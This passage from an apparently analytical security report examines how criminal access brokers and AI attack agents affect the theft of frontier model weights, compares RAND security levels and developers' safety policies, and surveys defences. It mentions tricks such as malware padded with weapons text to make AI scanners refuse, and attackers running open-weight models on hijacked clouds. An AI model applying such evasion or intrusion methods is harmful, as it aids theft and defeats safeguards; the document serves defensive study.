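Agents currently look more like a new source of supply for the market than a replacement for it. They have mostly produced large, unsorted collections of access, which suit a seller better than someone who wants a single victim, but none of the agent cases above includes a documented sale of access to a company's network. Agents' role as a source of supply could change quickly if they take over the later stages of an attack, and the theft from the software provider's 200 customers suggests that they have started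 to. A crew whose agents could handle 100 victims a month would get through 400 organisations in four months, and would have much less access left to sell.

### What should happen to prices?

No published price series covers the months since these attacks became common, so what follows is inference. If agents make it cheaper to break in, the price of ordinary access should fall. That fall could come from brokers producing more access or from buyers leaving the market, and telling which requires knowing the number of sales.

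| Main effect of agents | Price of ordinary access | Number of sales |
|---|---|---|
| Brokers can offer more | Falls | Rises |
| Buyers break in themselves | Falls | Falls |
| Buyers can exploit more victims | Rises | Rises |

If AI agents can search a small company's files and write the extortion letter, companies that were never worth the effort would become worth attacking, and crews would want more logins.

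ZeroFox's figures are weak evidence for the second row, though they appear to fit it because public listings and prices have both fallen. Prices had been falling since 2023, well before criminals had agents like these, and some sales have moved to private channels. The figures also stop in early 2026, before any of the cases described here. Rapid7's average is even weaker evidence because a few extreme listings probably distort it.

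A better test would track the median price of each type of access on the same forums, every quarter from 2025 to at least the end of 2027. Where possible, it would record what buyers paid, since asking prices can be unrealistic. It would also compare access obtained through software flaws with access obtained with stolen passwords. Agents seem to be most useful for exploiting flaws in software exposed to the internet, whereas infostealers had already made employees' passwords cheap. If agents are pushing prices down, access through software flaws should get cheaper faster. If both prices fall at the same rate, something else is probably responsible, such as police raids or victims refusing to pay.

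Few outsiders could run this test. ZeroFox and Rapid7 have the listings but see few completed sales. Police who seize a forum's escrow records would have much better data.

### Could a seller discover which login leads to an AI developer?

A broker may undercharge for a login to a small AI supplier because he doesn't know who the company's customers are. Agents could change this by looking up the customers of every victim in a batch.

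Suppose a broker has logins from 10,000 companies, two of which work for a frontier developer. At five minutes per company, a person would need about 830 hours to look them all up. If an agent could do it for one cent per company, the search would cost $100. These numbers are invented, but the difference is large enough that the conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact figures.

Criminals have already done parts of this work with AI. Anthropic (2025) described someone who used its model to analyse infostealer data and build profiles of the victims. Google's May report says attackers have asked models to describe large companies' departments and relationships with outside firms. They wanted to write convincing phishing messages, but the same questions would help a broker recognise a valuable supplier. The React2Keys software tested stolen keys on cloud, AI, payment and cryptocurrency services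 and ranked them by value, but there is no sign that it checked who the victims' customers were.

No public case shows a criminal using an agent to identify an AI developer's supplier. Doing so may be harder than the example suggests. Many suppliers sign confidentiality agreements, so an agent may find nothing about the relationship online. It will also flag companies that merely use the developer's products, and these companies vastly outnumber those with access to the developer's systems.

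If such sorting became common, most logins would probably get cheaper, while those leading to AI developers would get more expensive. The higher price would discourage ordinary criminals but hardly a government. Buyers would also no longer have to search through unlabelled logins to find the right one. Access to AI suppliers could therefore become more dangerous even as its price rose, because it would more often reach someone who wanted it.

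Researchers could test this by comparing the prices of logins to AI suppliers with prices for the same type of access to other companies of similar size in the same country. A growing gap would suggest that sellers had learned to recognise these logins. The absence of a gap would be weaker evidence, because a broker who recognised such a login might offer it privately to a buyer he already knew. There may also be only a handful of suitable listings each year.

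### Would agents bring a thief closer to the weights?

Getting a foothold is only the first of the four stages in stealing a model's weights. The novice thief in the invented example had a 0.01 chance of passing each stage, or 1 in 100 million overall. If an agent raised only his chance of getting a foothold, to 0.5, his overall chance would still be just 1 in 2 million. If it also raised his chance at each of the three later stages to 0.05, his overall chance would be about 1 in 16,000. The three later improvements together would multiply his chance by 125, compared with 50 for the first.

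It is uncertain how much agents help with those later stages. Google wrote in May that leading models struggled with the complicated permission systems of large companies, but models have improved a lot since. Anthropic sees a greater risk in AI making work faster and broader throughout an attack than in AI writing exploits in bulk.

According to Google's November report, the current agent tools also "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to catch. That is acceptable to someone who wants 1,900 servers a day and doesn't care if half of the owners notice, but not to a thief who needs weeks inside one closely monitored network. Google expects the tools to become stealthier.

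### Defenders have the same tools

Defenders can use AI to find flaws before criminals do. Google uses an agent called Big Sleep to look for flaws in software and CodeMender to fix them. Google also found the flaw that criminals planned to use in the mass attack it described in May, and warned the software's maker. Google thinks this may have prevented the attack, though it doesn't say whether it used AI to find the flaw.

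Many attackers' agents run on AI companies' models, so these companies have the unusual advantage of being able to see what the agents are doing and close the accounts. SecurityBrief US reports that Google disabled accounts and other resources behind several of the campaigns Google described in September, and used what it learned to improve its models' safeguards. Anthropic has adjusted its automatic detection to look for the behaviour of the most dangerous of the 832 users it banned.

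AI companies cannot see what attackers ask a model when the attackers run it themselves. A suspected Chinese group that Google calls UNC6508 appears to have done this by installing open-weight models in cloud systems it had broken into. When attackers use stolen keys, the AI company can still see the activity but may at first blame the wrong customer. Some attackers also try to defeat AI tools that check software for malware. TeamPCP added text about biological and nuclear weapons to some of its programs, probably so that the AI would refuse to examine them.

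Criminals who rely on automation can also be careless. CloudSEK got into the React2Keys criminal's systems and recovered a 1.9-million-line log of stolen data. Google learned about the fully automated attack from a server the hackers had left exposed. Both discoveries gave defenders far more information than they usually get from a victim's network.

There is little evidence yet that defenders are ahead. Google counted 22 previously unknown flaws that attackers exploited in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. AI may not have caused the whole increase, and one month is a short period. Disclosures of flaws also nearly doubled between January and August, possibly in part because defenders found more of them.

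Finding and fixing flaws faster also helps attackers, because each published fix shows them where to look. The system in Google's November report turned fixes into attacks automatically, so a fix benefits those who install it first. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) advises companies on resisting intrusions at this speed, but the React2Keys criminal didn't need to be fast, since he used a flaw for which a fix had been available for about a year.

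## Do the security levels set for AI developers allow for bought access?

An AI developer can't defend itself against every attacker, so it has to decide which ones to stop. The best-known guide for this is RAND's 2024 scheme, which sets out five classes of attacker and five matching levels of defence. RAND describes each class by the attacker's money, time, skill and access. Someone who buys from an access broker starts with access that another criminal has already gained, so he may be more dangerous than his own means suggest.

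The two lowest security levels handle bought access poorly. The higher levels do better because they are designed for the possibility that an attacker may already be inside. But they also require suppliers to be about as secure as the developer, which few small suppliers could manage.

### Five classes of attacker

Each operational capacity class (OC) has an upper limit, which RAND defines as follows:

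| Class | People | Time | Budget | What they start with | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional skill | Several days | $1,000 | No hacking infrastructure and no access to the target | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal infrastructure but no access | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major infrastructure but no access, except for insiders | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
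| OC4 | 100, from several professions | One year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover | Many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The few operations that the most capable states care about most |

The budget for each level covers a single operation and is a poor guide to the attacker's total wealth. A capable criminal group counts as OC2 when it attacks a company it has little interest in. RAND thinks the leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5.

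Insiders are hard to classify by budget and skill. A disgruntled researcher may have no money and no hacking skills, but he can already open files that ten professional criminals would need months to reach. RAND puts him in OC3 with the criminals because defending against either costs about the same.

### Five levels of defence

Security level 1 (SL1) should stop most OC1 attacks, SL2 most OC2 attacks, and so on. Each level includes everything required by the levels below it.

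| Level | Main additions |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Access for relevant staff only, two proofs of identity for sensitive accounts, commercial security software, prompt updates |
| SL2 | Weights kept only on servers, hardware security keys, outside penetration tests, a security team on call day and night, reviews of suppliers' security |
| SL3 | A few centrally managed copies of the weights, software that lets staff use them without copying them, two-person approval of changes to sensitive code, a programme against insider threats |
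| SL4 | Weights on physically separate systems, hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing |
| SL5 | Complete network isolation except where customers use the model, supervised access for everyone, software and hardware only from the developer or extremely reliable suppliers |

In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve and expected developers to need help from national security agencies to reach it. The levels are estimates, based largely on interviews with experts, of what it would take to stop each class of attacker, and RAND warned that they are not a formal standard.

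The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

### What can each class afford to buy?

Two lone hackers might each have $10,000 and a month to attack the same developer. One spends the first three weeks finding a way in. The other buys an employee's login for $2,000 on the first day, and still has $8,000 and almost the entire month. Both belong in OC2, but the second is clearly more dangerous.

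In these classes, money, time, skill and access increase together. RAND acknowledges that this is a simplification and suggests that developers adjust their defences for attackers who don't fit. A broker's customers often won't fit, because they can buy a lot of someone else's time for little money. For example, an OC1 operation lasts several days, but ZeroFox estimates that a broker's preparation usually takes weeks.

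The prices that ZeroFox and Rapid7 report for different kinds of access show what the three lower classes could afford:

| Access | Usual price | OC1, with $1,000 | OC2, with $10,000 | OC3, with $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data from one infected computer | About $10 | About 100 | About 1,000 | Any number |
| Remote login with few privileges | $100 to $2,000 | The cheaper ones | Yes | Yes |
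| Ordinary employee's domain account | $500 to $5,000 | The cheapest | Yes | Yes |
| Administrator of one computer | $1,000 to $10,000 | Only at the lowest price | Yes | Yes |
| Domain administrator | About $8,200 on average | No | An average one | Yes |
| Large enterprise or critical sector | $50,000 to $100,000 or more | No | No | About ten at $100,000 |

The two state classes could buy anything on this list. An amateur could afford a basic login, and a lone professional could buy an average domain administrator's account with $1,800 left over. These prices are for ordinary companies, though, and the same type of account at a frontier developer would presumably cost far more.

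RAND also mentions a phishing service that can get around two-factor authentication and rents for $400 a month, which even an amateur could afford. But even the cheapest previously unknown software flaw would use up the whole OC2 budget, and the most expensive would cost more than twice the OC3 budget.

Buying access does not give an amateur the capabilities of a crime syndicate, because he still has to get from the initial foothold to the model weights with his own skills.

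Access can also pass from less capable attackers to more capable ones. An intelligence service can take over a petty criminal's foothold, as Russian spies did with computers infected by Amadey. An intrusion that began as OC2 then continues as OC4.

### Do the budgets already include purchases?

Defenders of RAND's scheme can point out that an attacker can spend his budget on anything, including a login. "No preexisting access" describes his position before the operation begins, so he could buy access after that and still belong to the same class of attacker. RAND also knew about the market in 2024, since it discussed bought passwords and the prices of software flaws.

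Its estimates of what each class can do support this reply to some extent. RAND asked experts how likely a single operation would be to succeed with each method against an average technology company with roughly SL1 security. Three of the methods are especially relevant to bought access:

| Method | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using exposed passwords and keys | 40–60% | 40–60% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
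| Extending illegitimate access | 20–40% | 40–60% | Over 80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Going through vendors with access to information | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% |

The experts gave even an amateur about a 50% chance of using exposed passwords successfully, so they didn't assume that a low-budget attacker would need the skill to break in himself. They gave a lone professional similar odds with the second method, which includes using bought passwords.

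The experts' estimates for vendors are harder to reconcile with the market. They gave an amateur at most a one-in-five chance of making any progress through a vendor, even though he could afford an underpriced login to a small supplier. The estimates may still be right, because many supplier logins don't bring a buyer close to the weights and an amateur wouldn't know which to buy. But they seem less reliable if AI agents can sort through thousands of logins and find the few useful ones.

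A small rise in attackers' chance of success could move a protection to a lower security level. RAND generally places a protection at the lowest level whose attackers have more than a 20 per cent chance of succeeding without it. Strong protections against compromised suppliers are at SL3. If cheap logins raised a lone professional's chance of succeeding through a supplier from 15 to 25 per cent, the same rule would put those protections in SL2. However, RAND did not apply the rule mechanically, and SL2 already includes a review of suppliers.

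Newer research suggests that some methods have become easier for weak attackers. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up about research secrets, reports that experts considered software supply chain attacks feasible even for amateurs. Experts consulted in 2024 had given amateurs no more than a 20 per cent chance of success with this method. The two studies asked about different targets and consulted different groups, so the change may not be a real trend.

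The reply holds better for money than for time and skill. A $2,000 login fits easily into a $10,000 budget, but the buyer's class doesn't count the weeks of work behind it. RAND makes a similar point about governments, which can reuse tools and software flaws in many operations, so each attack costs them much less than its total cost would suggest. Brokers give small criminals some of that advantage by spreading the cost of breaking in over many customers.

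### How much does each level lose?

If a criminal buys the working login of an engineer at an AI developer, how much it helps him depends on the developer's security level.

Bought access weakens **SL1** the most. The second proof of identity is usually a text message or a code from an app, and a stolen session cookie can let an intruder skip this step. The developer gives access to the weights only to relevant groups of employees and keeps a log, but if the stolen account belongs to an engineer in one of those groups, the log may be the main safeguard left. A developer at this level also trusts employees to keep sensitive files on company systems, which does not stop an intruder from copying them elsewhere.

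**SL2** makes a stolen password much less useful, because anyone interacting directly with the weights must use a hardware security key, either every time or whenever a short period, such as 60 seconds, has passed since the last check. The weights are encrypted and can't be stored on laptops.

But at SL2 the whole relevant development team may have access, and researchers can make extra copies of the weights on other company servers. Staff can also connect from outside through a VPN, and VPN access is one of the most common kinds that brokers sell. Most importantly, RAND says that SL2 does not take insiders into account and that they are one of the biggest risks to a system at this level. Someone who buys a login looks like an insider, and if the buyer also controls the engineer's laptop, he may be able to use a session that the engineer has opened with the key.

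Planning for bought access starts at **SL3**, where RAND tells developers to assume that attackers have "unexpected access or capabilities", whatever the reason. Its measures against disloyal employees also work against someone who has stolen an employee's account. No single engineer can read the weights directly or approve a change to the code that protects them. Nobody has permanent access, and a security officer reviews sensitive actions before they take effect.

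RAND also proposes limits on how many people can do each kind of work at SL3. At most 100 may run their own code on the weights with limits on the output, 50 may work with them freely on an isolated network, and 20 may make copies. In a company with 5,000 employees, a randomly chosen login would have a 2 per cent chance of belonging to one of the 100 and a 0.4 per cent chance of belonging to one of the 20. Those odds apply to a thief who buys whatever login a broker happens to have, and would be better for one who can choose which employee to target.

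Under **SL4**, the weights sit on separate machines with a few closely managed connections to the outside, so an ordinary office login is almost useless for stealing them. RAND suggests that hardware should limit everything that leaves those machines to about 5 per cent of the model's size each year. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, so even the compressed, partial copy of 125 gigabytes in the earlier example would take two and a half years to get out. However, a popular service has to send out far more data than this, and RAND says that the right limit needs more research.

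SL5 requires even more isolation, so someone with a bought login would probably have to use it to attack a software or equipment supplier, or to learn which employee to approach in person.

The higher levels also require independent layers of defence, meaning that each layer must hold even if all the others have failed. SL3 requires two layers, SL4 four and SL5 eight. Suppose each layer stops 90 per cent of attackers and bought access defeats one layer. The attacker's chance of success then rises from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 at SL3, and from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 at SL4. Both are tenfold increases, but the purchase adds nine percentage points to the risk at SL3 and only 0.09 at SL4.

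These figures are invented, and a login to the office network shouldn't defeat any of the layers around the weights if the developer has built them properly. But a company can believe it is at SL3 while an old backup or a forgotten administrator account gives the buyer a way around both layers.

### Is a supplier's login an insider or an outsider?

A criminal who logs in as a developer's contractor does not clearly fit any of RAND's classes. He is an outsider with no loyalty to the company and little knowledge of it, but he uses a genuine account. The developer's monitoring software may record only that a contractor has started work.

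What a buyer can do with an account depends more on the account's access than on who employs its owner. The account of an outside technician who manages staff laptops, for example, could be more useful to a thief than most employees' accounts. It therefore makes sense to treat a supplier's account like an insider's account with the same access, and to assume that someone hostile may be using it.

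RAND's requirements for suppliers become stricter at each level. At SL1, developers check the reputation of important software before using it. At SL2, their security team reviews all new suppliers, who must meet the developer's requirements. SL3 requires any supplier whose staff, code or services could reach sensitive material to have security "commensurate with that of the organization". No outside service may have access to the weights.

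The SL3 rule is the right response to the trade in access, because a broker's customer will look for the weakest company that can reach what he wants. But it would be very hard for a small company to follow. SL3 also requires a security team of at least two dozen people or 5 per cent of the workforce, whichever is larger. A developer with 5,000 employees would need 250 security staff, while a data-labelling firm with 50 employees would need 24, almost half its workforce.

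"Commensurate" presumably doesn't have to mean identical, and the small firm could hire an outside security company. A cheaper solution is for the developer to give the firm so little access that it no longer needs SL3 security. For instance, graders could work in a browser on the developer's own system and see only the answers they are grading.

A developer that followed every rule at SL3 might still not prevent an incident like the one involving Claude Mythos Preview, in which outsiders used an unreleased model through a supplier's environment. RAND's levels mainly address theft of the weights. They include some limits on queries, partly because a thief could use the answers to imitate the model, but a supplier that tests an unreleased model must be able to use it. Someone who buys a tester's login can use the model too, without stealing the weights.

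### Why research secrets are harder to protect

At SL3 and above, the main defence against a bought login is to keep the weights off systems that ordinary accounts can reach. This works much less well for research ideas, which are in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define a separate set of five levels for these "algorithmic insights", such as a new method that makes training more efficient.

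They identify 44 ways to obtain such insights, six of them new. An intruder may need to read only one short document or watch one conversation. Several of the methods, including the use of exposed passwords, are feasible for every class of attacker, even amateurs. They attribute this mainly to mistakes by the defender's staff, so a developer could meaningfully reduce the risk by being more careful.

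Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, or dividing up information so that each person and account can see only part of it. A criminal who buys a researcher's login then gets that researcher's project but not the whole design of the next model. Compartmentalisation also means that researchers learn less from each other. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect it to noticeably affect daily work at the third level and to change how the whole organisation operates at the fourth and fifth.

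A developer can protect its model weights and its research at different security levels. The study gives the example of a company with level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its research. Such a company would be well prepared for someone who bought an engineer's login to steal a model, but much less prepared for someone who used that login to read the engineer's notes. When a developer announces a security level, it should therefore say what the level protects.

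### Which attackers do developers promise to stop?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, originally required stronger security as its models became more capable. Its third level, ASL-3, required the weights to be what Anthropic called "highly protected against non-state attackers". On paper, that covers criminals who buy access to a network, because the requirement applies however the attackers get in.

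Anthropic narrowed the standard in May 2025, the same month it first applied ASL-3 to a model. The policy had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) excluded any insider who was either sophisticated or compromised by a state, a change Anthropic described as a minor revision to a footnote.

ASL-3 under that version was narrower than RAND's SL3, which is meant to stop insiders as senior as a leading researcher. Excluding such insiders is understandable, since a skilled employee with years of knowledge is extremely hard to stop. But whether the promise covers an attack depends on who is using the account, which the company may not know. A criminal with a bought login is still a non-state attacker, so the promise covers him. If he sells the login to an intelligence service, the promise no longer covers the person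 using the account, and the company might not be able to tell from its logs that the user has changed.

Controls against ordinary criminals would still make a government's first steps harder, but they might fail later, when its hackers used skills that the seller of the access lacked.

Anthropic's plans for ASL-3 also covered some supplier risks. In October 2024, Anthropic said it intended to scan outside software before using it, buy staff devices directly from vetted manufacturers and hire testers to simulate an attack through the software supply chain. These plans were not binding, and they mostly concerned the products that suppliers deliver. A criminal who logs in with a contractor's genuine account doesn't need to tamper with those products.

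Anthropic rewrote its whole Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and now publishes Risk Reports about its models and a Frontier Safety Roadmap with detailed goals. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, covers the old ASLs in an appendix.

Critics consider the new approach much weaker. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that it leaves "almost no meaningful commitments at all around decisions about model releases". He objects that Anthropic now has to make a good argument that a release is safe, but also decides what counts as a good argument. There has been some check on this since April 2026, because the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers. A reviewer could usefully examine what would happen if an outsider had a supplier's login.

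OpenAI also ties its security to what a model can do. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* distinguishes between High and Critical capabilities. According to the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, High capability in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI research triggers security controls, but that version did not yet specify the response to Critical capability.

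That gap became important in August 2026, when OpenAI decided that its upcoming Astra model might have reached the Critical level for hacking. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting the framework, partly in response to that finding. The 2025 terms may therefore be out of date.

OpenAI said its new measures would include recommending security controls to outside testers for the riskier tests. This could make a bought login to a testing firm less useful. But a recommendation is weaker than a contractual requirement, and the tester with the worst security may be the least likely to follow it.

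Other developers' 2025 policies varied a good deal. Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework referred to RAND's levels. It recommended security roughly equal to SL2 for models that could significantly help with biological weapons or hacking, SL3 for those that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for those that could fully automate it.

Google's recommendation of SL2 looks low when attackers can buy access from brokers. SL2 is meant to stop a lone professional with $10,000 but not an insider, and that professional can buy an employee's login for a fraction of his budget. Google may well protect its models better than its policy requires, since the recommendations are minimums and the company has one of the world's largest security teams.

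xAI's policy of August 2025 described security sufficient to prevent a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models. That is close to Anthropic's original wording, without the exclusions for insiders. Meta's policy of February 2025 required protection against hacking and exfiltration for its most dangerous models, and limited who could use them, but did not set the protection by class of attacker. Companies revise these documents often, so the 2025 wording of all three is a guide to how they approached the problem and not necessarily to their current terms.

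A promise to stop "non-state" attackers sounds broader than SL2, since the most capable criminal groups are in OC3. But unless the company explains how it tests its defences, outsiders can't tell whether it means to stop ten professionals with $1 million or one with $10,000 and a bought login.

### What does the law require?

A law can require a developer to keep its weights secure or to publish a security policy. These duties overlap, but a company could meet the publication requirement with a policy that wouldn't stop a competent thief.

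The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which include the most capable models, to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. The Act does not specify which attackers "adequate" protection must stop.

Companies can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security asks them to set a goal that names the attackers they intend to stop. These must include outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects. A criminal with a bought login should therefore fall under the goal whether the company classifies him as an outsider or an insider. The chapter also calls for background checks on employees and contractors who could get access to an unreleased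 model's weights. These checks help against a dishonest contractor but not against someone who has bought an honest contractor's password.

The code leaves companies some room to decide how capable these attackers are. A company could plan for careless or angry employees but exclude the most sophisticated ones, as Anthropic did in 2025. It is unclear whether a regulator would accept this. Signing the code is also voluntary. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign any of the code, though the Act itself applies to both.

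California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, mainly requires disclosure. Since January 2026, large developers have had to publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer by people inside or outside the company. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation.

SB 53 does not set a minimum level of security. A developer that promised SL2 and achieved it would be in a better legal position than one that promised SL4 and fell short, even if the second had far stronger defences. This gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep promises vague or modest. But a published policy lets customers, journalists and rival companies see when a developer lowers its standards, which might discourage it from doing so.

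OpenAI (2026) says that its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, explains how the company's practices align with both California's law and the EU code. The framework has a chapter on managing security risks, but OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* remains the basis for how the company handles the most serious ones.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach to California's. It requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents within 72 hours. As of early December 2026, it was due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

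Under California's SB 53, unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft, counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury. If a developer discovered that someone had bought a contractor's login and copied a model, the law would not necessarily require it to report the theft to the state, although other laws or contracts might. Without a report, the authorities would have less chance of finding the broker who sold the login or warning other developers that use the same contractor.

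## What can developers, contractors and police do about it?

Several people usually handle a stolen login before someone uses it to do serious damage, and defenders can intervene at each step. They can make the login worthless before anyone sells it, detect the sale, or limit the buyer to one account. Police can also target the market. Hardly anyone has published a trial of these measures, so much of the evidence comes from known break-ins and changes in criminals' methods.

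### Making stolen logins worthless

A hardware security key is a small device that an employee plugs in or taps when signing in. The website sends a challenge, and the key returns a signature that is valid only for that website's address. A thief who has copied the employee's password can't produce the signature, and a fake login page can't collect one that works on the real site.

Rapid7 linked 44 per cent of break-ins to missing or lax multi-factor authentication. Better sign-in would not have prevented all of them, because some of the intruders would have found another route. ZeroFox's *2027 Threat Forecast* reports that phishing-resistant sign-in methods are pushing attackers towards stealing tokens and sessions instead. This suggests that the sign-in methods work, since criminals have little reason to abandon phishing if it still succeeds.

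The keys are cheap. If one costs $30, a contractor with 50 employees could give everyone a key and a spare for $3,000. Replacing old software that doesn't accept keys can cost much more.

When an employee loses a key, the help desk must be able to let them back in, and an attacker can exploit this by pretending to be that employee. According to Microsoft figures cited by ZeroFox, attempts to deceive people through calls on Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting software, had reached nearly ten times their mid-2025 level by the end of June 2026. Before resetting anything, a help desk should confirm the caller's identity through a separate channel, such as by calling a number already on file.

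Hardware keys also don't protect a session after the employee has signed in. Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026), in *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials*, explain that malware on a computer can read the files and memory where the browser keeps its session cookies, and that no software can reliably prevent this. Google's solution is to make the copied cookie useless on any other computer:

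1. When the employee signs in, a security chip in the computer creates a pair of matching keys. The private key can't leave the chip, while the website keeps the public one.
2. The website gives the browser a cookie that soon expires.
3. To get the next cookie, the browser has to prove that it still has access to the private key.

A thief can use a copied session cookie only until it expires. If it expires after ten minutes, a criminal who sells infostealer data days later has no working session to offer. But malware that stays on the employee's computer may still be able to act through the browser, so the company also has to find and clean the device.

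Ackerman and colleagues report "a significant reduction in session theft" where Google has used the system, but give no figure. Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026) says the protection has been on by default since May for customers who use Google's office software, Workspace, in Chrome on Windows. Other websites must add support themselves, so a contractor depends on the makers of its other software to do so.

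The system also had two large gaps when Google described it in April. It did not yet protect computers without a suitable chip, or the whole chain of sessions in single sign-on, where an employee signs in once to reach many services. Most large companies use single sign-on, so a thief might still find an unprotected session at one of the connected services.

Programs also need credentials, but they can't tap a hardware key, so developers can give them tokens that expire after minutes or hours and renew automatically. If the key that Cursor gave Fireworks had expired within an hour, the thief might have had to use it while he was still inside Fireworks' systems.

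Short-lived tokens don't stop a thief who controls the machine that receives them. *Google Warns AI Agent Attacks Put MSPs, Cloud Customers at Risk* (Lojo, 2026) describes malware from TeamPCP that takes tokens from the memory of machines that build software. The group uses the tokens to publish contaminated packages with genuine digital signatures, and these packages can pass the automatic checks that AI coding agents rely on.

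A company's own sign-in system also doesn't protect tokens that its suppliers hold. *Ransomware access brokers are moving their deals off public forums* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that between August 2025 and June 2026, hackers using the ShinyHunters name stole tokens from the software suppliers Salesloft Drift, Gainsight and Klue. They used the tokens to reach data that the suppliers' customers kept at Salesforce, which stores sales records. Hardware keys for the customers' employees would not have stopped them, because the tokens belonged to sessions that the customers had already authorised.

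### Noticing a sale

A company can learn from a broker's advertisement that an attack is coming, but fewer advertisements are now public. Pogorelec reports that the encrypted messenger Tox has become the most common place for private deals. Many of the remaining public advertisements don't name the victim.

These limits multiply. Suppose brokers advertise half of their sales publicly, a third of those advertisements contain enough detail to identify the victim, and someone warns the victim in time in half of those cases. Victims would get a timely warning about only one sale in 12. The fractions are guesses, but they show why a company shouldn't assume its network is secure because no one has advertised access to it on the forums.

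Infostealer data is more useful to watch because it contains email addresses and web domains, so a company can recognise itself in the data without the seller's help. Some of this data is now free to check. Police recovered about 6.4 million stolen logins from more than 40,000 victims in November 2026. Martin (2026), in *European authorities take down SteaIC malware servers for second time this year*, reports that people can look themselves up on Have I Been Pwned, a public website, and on a site run by the Dutch police.

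After a match, the company has to change the employee's password, end their open sessions, replace every key on the device, and clean or replace the device, because the infostealer copied everything the browser held. The match may still come too late, since criminals may have had the data for months before police found a copy.

A company can also plant fake logins by saving an invented administrator's password in employees' browsers and raising an alarm if anyone tries it. Brokers usually test logins before selling them, so the alarm could go off before a sale, whether public or private. Dragos's experiment with AI services showed that outsiders do try planted logins, though it did not test whether brokers do. The method costs little, but a thief who uses only real passwords won't trigger the alarm.

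These warnings are less useful if nobody acts on them quickly. ZeroFox expects the time between a break-in and a sale to shrink as brokers automate their checks and listings. Lojo argues that defenders can't leave alerts in a queue for a person to read when agents can collect thousands of logins in under six hours, as they did in the case Google reported in September.

A company can suspend a suspicious account automatically and let a person decide whether to restore it. Rapid7 recommends looking for logins at strange hours or from unfamiliar places, and for accounts that suddenly gain privileges. If a contractor's grader in Manila always works during the day, the system could suspend her account when someone signs in from Europe during the Manila night. The system will sometimes lock out real employees who are travelling, which is annoying but usually easy to fix. A careful buyer of stolen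 access can route his connection through a computer near the victim's office, so these checks work best against hurried attackers.

### Making a foothold worth little

A developer should assume that some buyers of network access will get in unnoticed, so the most important protection is to keep model weights on systems that office and supplier accounts can't connect to.

There is little evidence of how well this works. The attacker who breached Cursor used stolen secrets to get into several internal services but, according to Cursor, never reached its production systems. Anthropic says the group that used Claude Mythos Preview stayed within the supplier's environment. Both companies benefit from making these claims, and neither case involved anyone known to be seeking model weights.

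Separation makes research more awkward, because engineers like to open a model's files directly and copy them to whichever machine is free. The restricted interfaces that Shah and colleagues recommend would let researchers work normally, but they take time to build, and a flaw in one could expose the weights to anyone allowed to use it.

Requiring two people to approve access to the weights is a fairly small burden. If 100 researchers each make one request a week and a colleague spends five minutes checking it, the checks take about eight hours a week. The delays are probably a bigger burden than the checking, especially when a training run fails at night and the only person who can approve access is asleep.

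The rule fails if approvers stop reading what they approve, if a thief controls two accounts, or if he controls an engineer's laptop and waits until a colleague has approved a genuine request. Approvers should therefore see exactly which files a request covers and where those files will be sent, and should approve it on their own devices.

Confidential computing is designed to protect weights while a model is running. Ordinary encryption protects them in storage, but a chip has to decrypt them to run the model, and someone with enough control over the machine can copy them then. With confidential computing, a separate key server releases the decryption key only after the chip proves that it is genuine and running approved software. The weights stay encrypted everywhere outside a protected part of the hardware.

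Letting only approved software read a model's weights would make a domain administrator's login, or even a cloud provider's, much less useful for stealing them. It doesn't help if the approved software has a flaw that leaks the weights, or if the thief can change the list of approved software. A developer also needs suitable chips and engineers who know how to use them.

The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted considered confidential computing and tamper-proof hardware important, but put neither among their six most cost-effective priorities. Better instructions for top-level attack testing ranked second, and plans for responding to incidents third. A developer that hasn't yet tested its ordinary defences would therefore probably gain more from doing so before adopting either technology. Some of the paper's authors work for a company that sells such testing, so independent reviewers checked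 whether this had influenced the recommendations.

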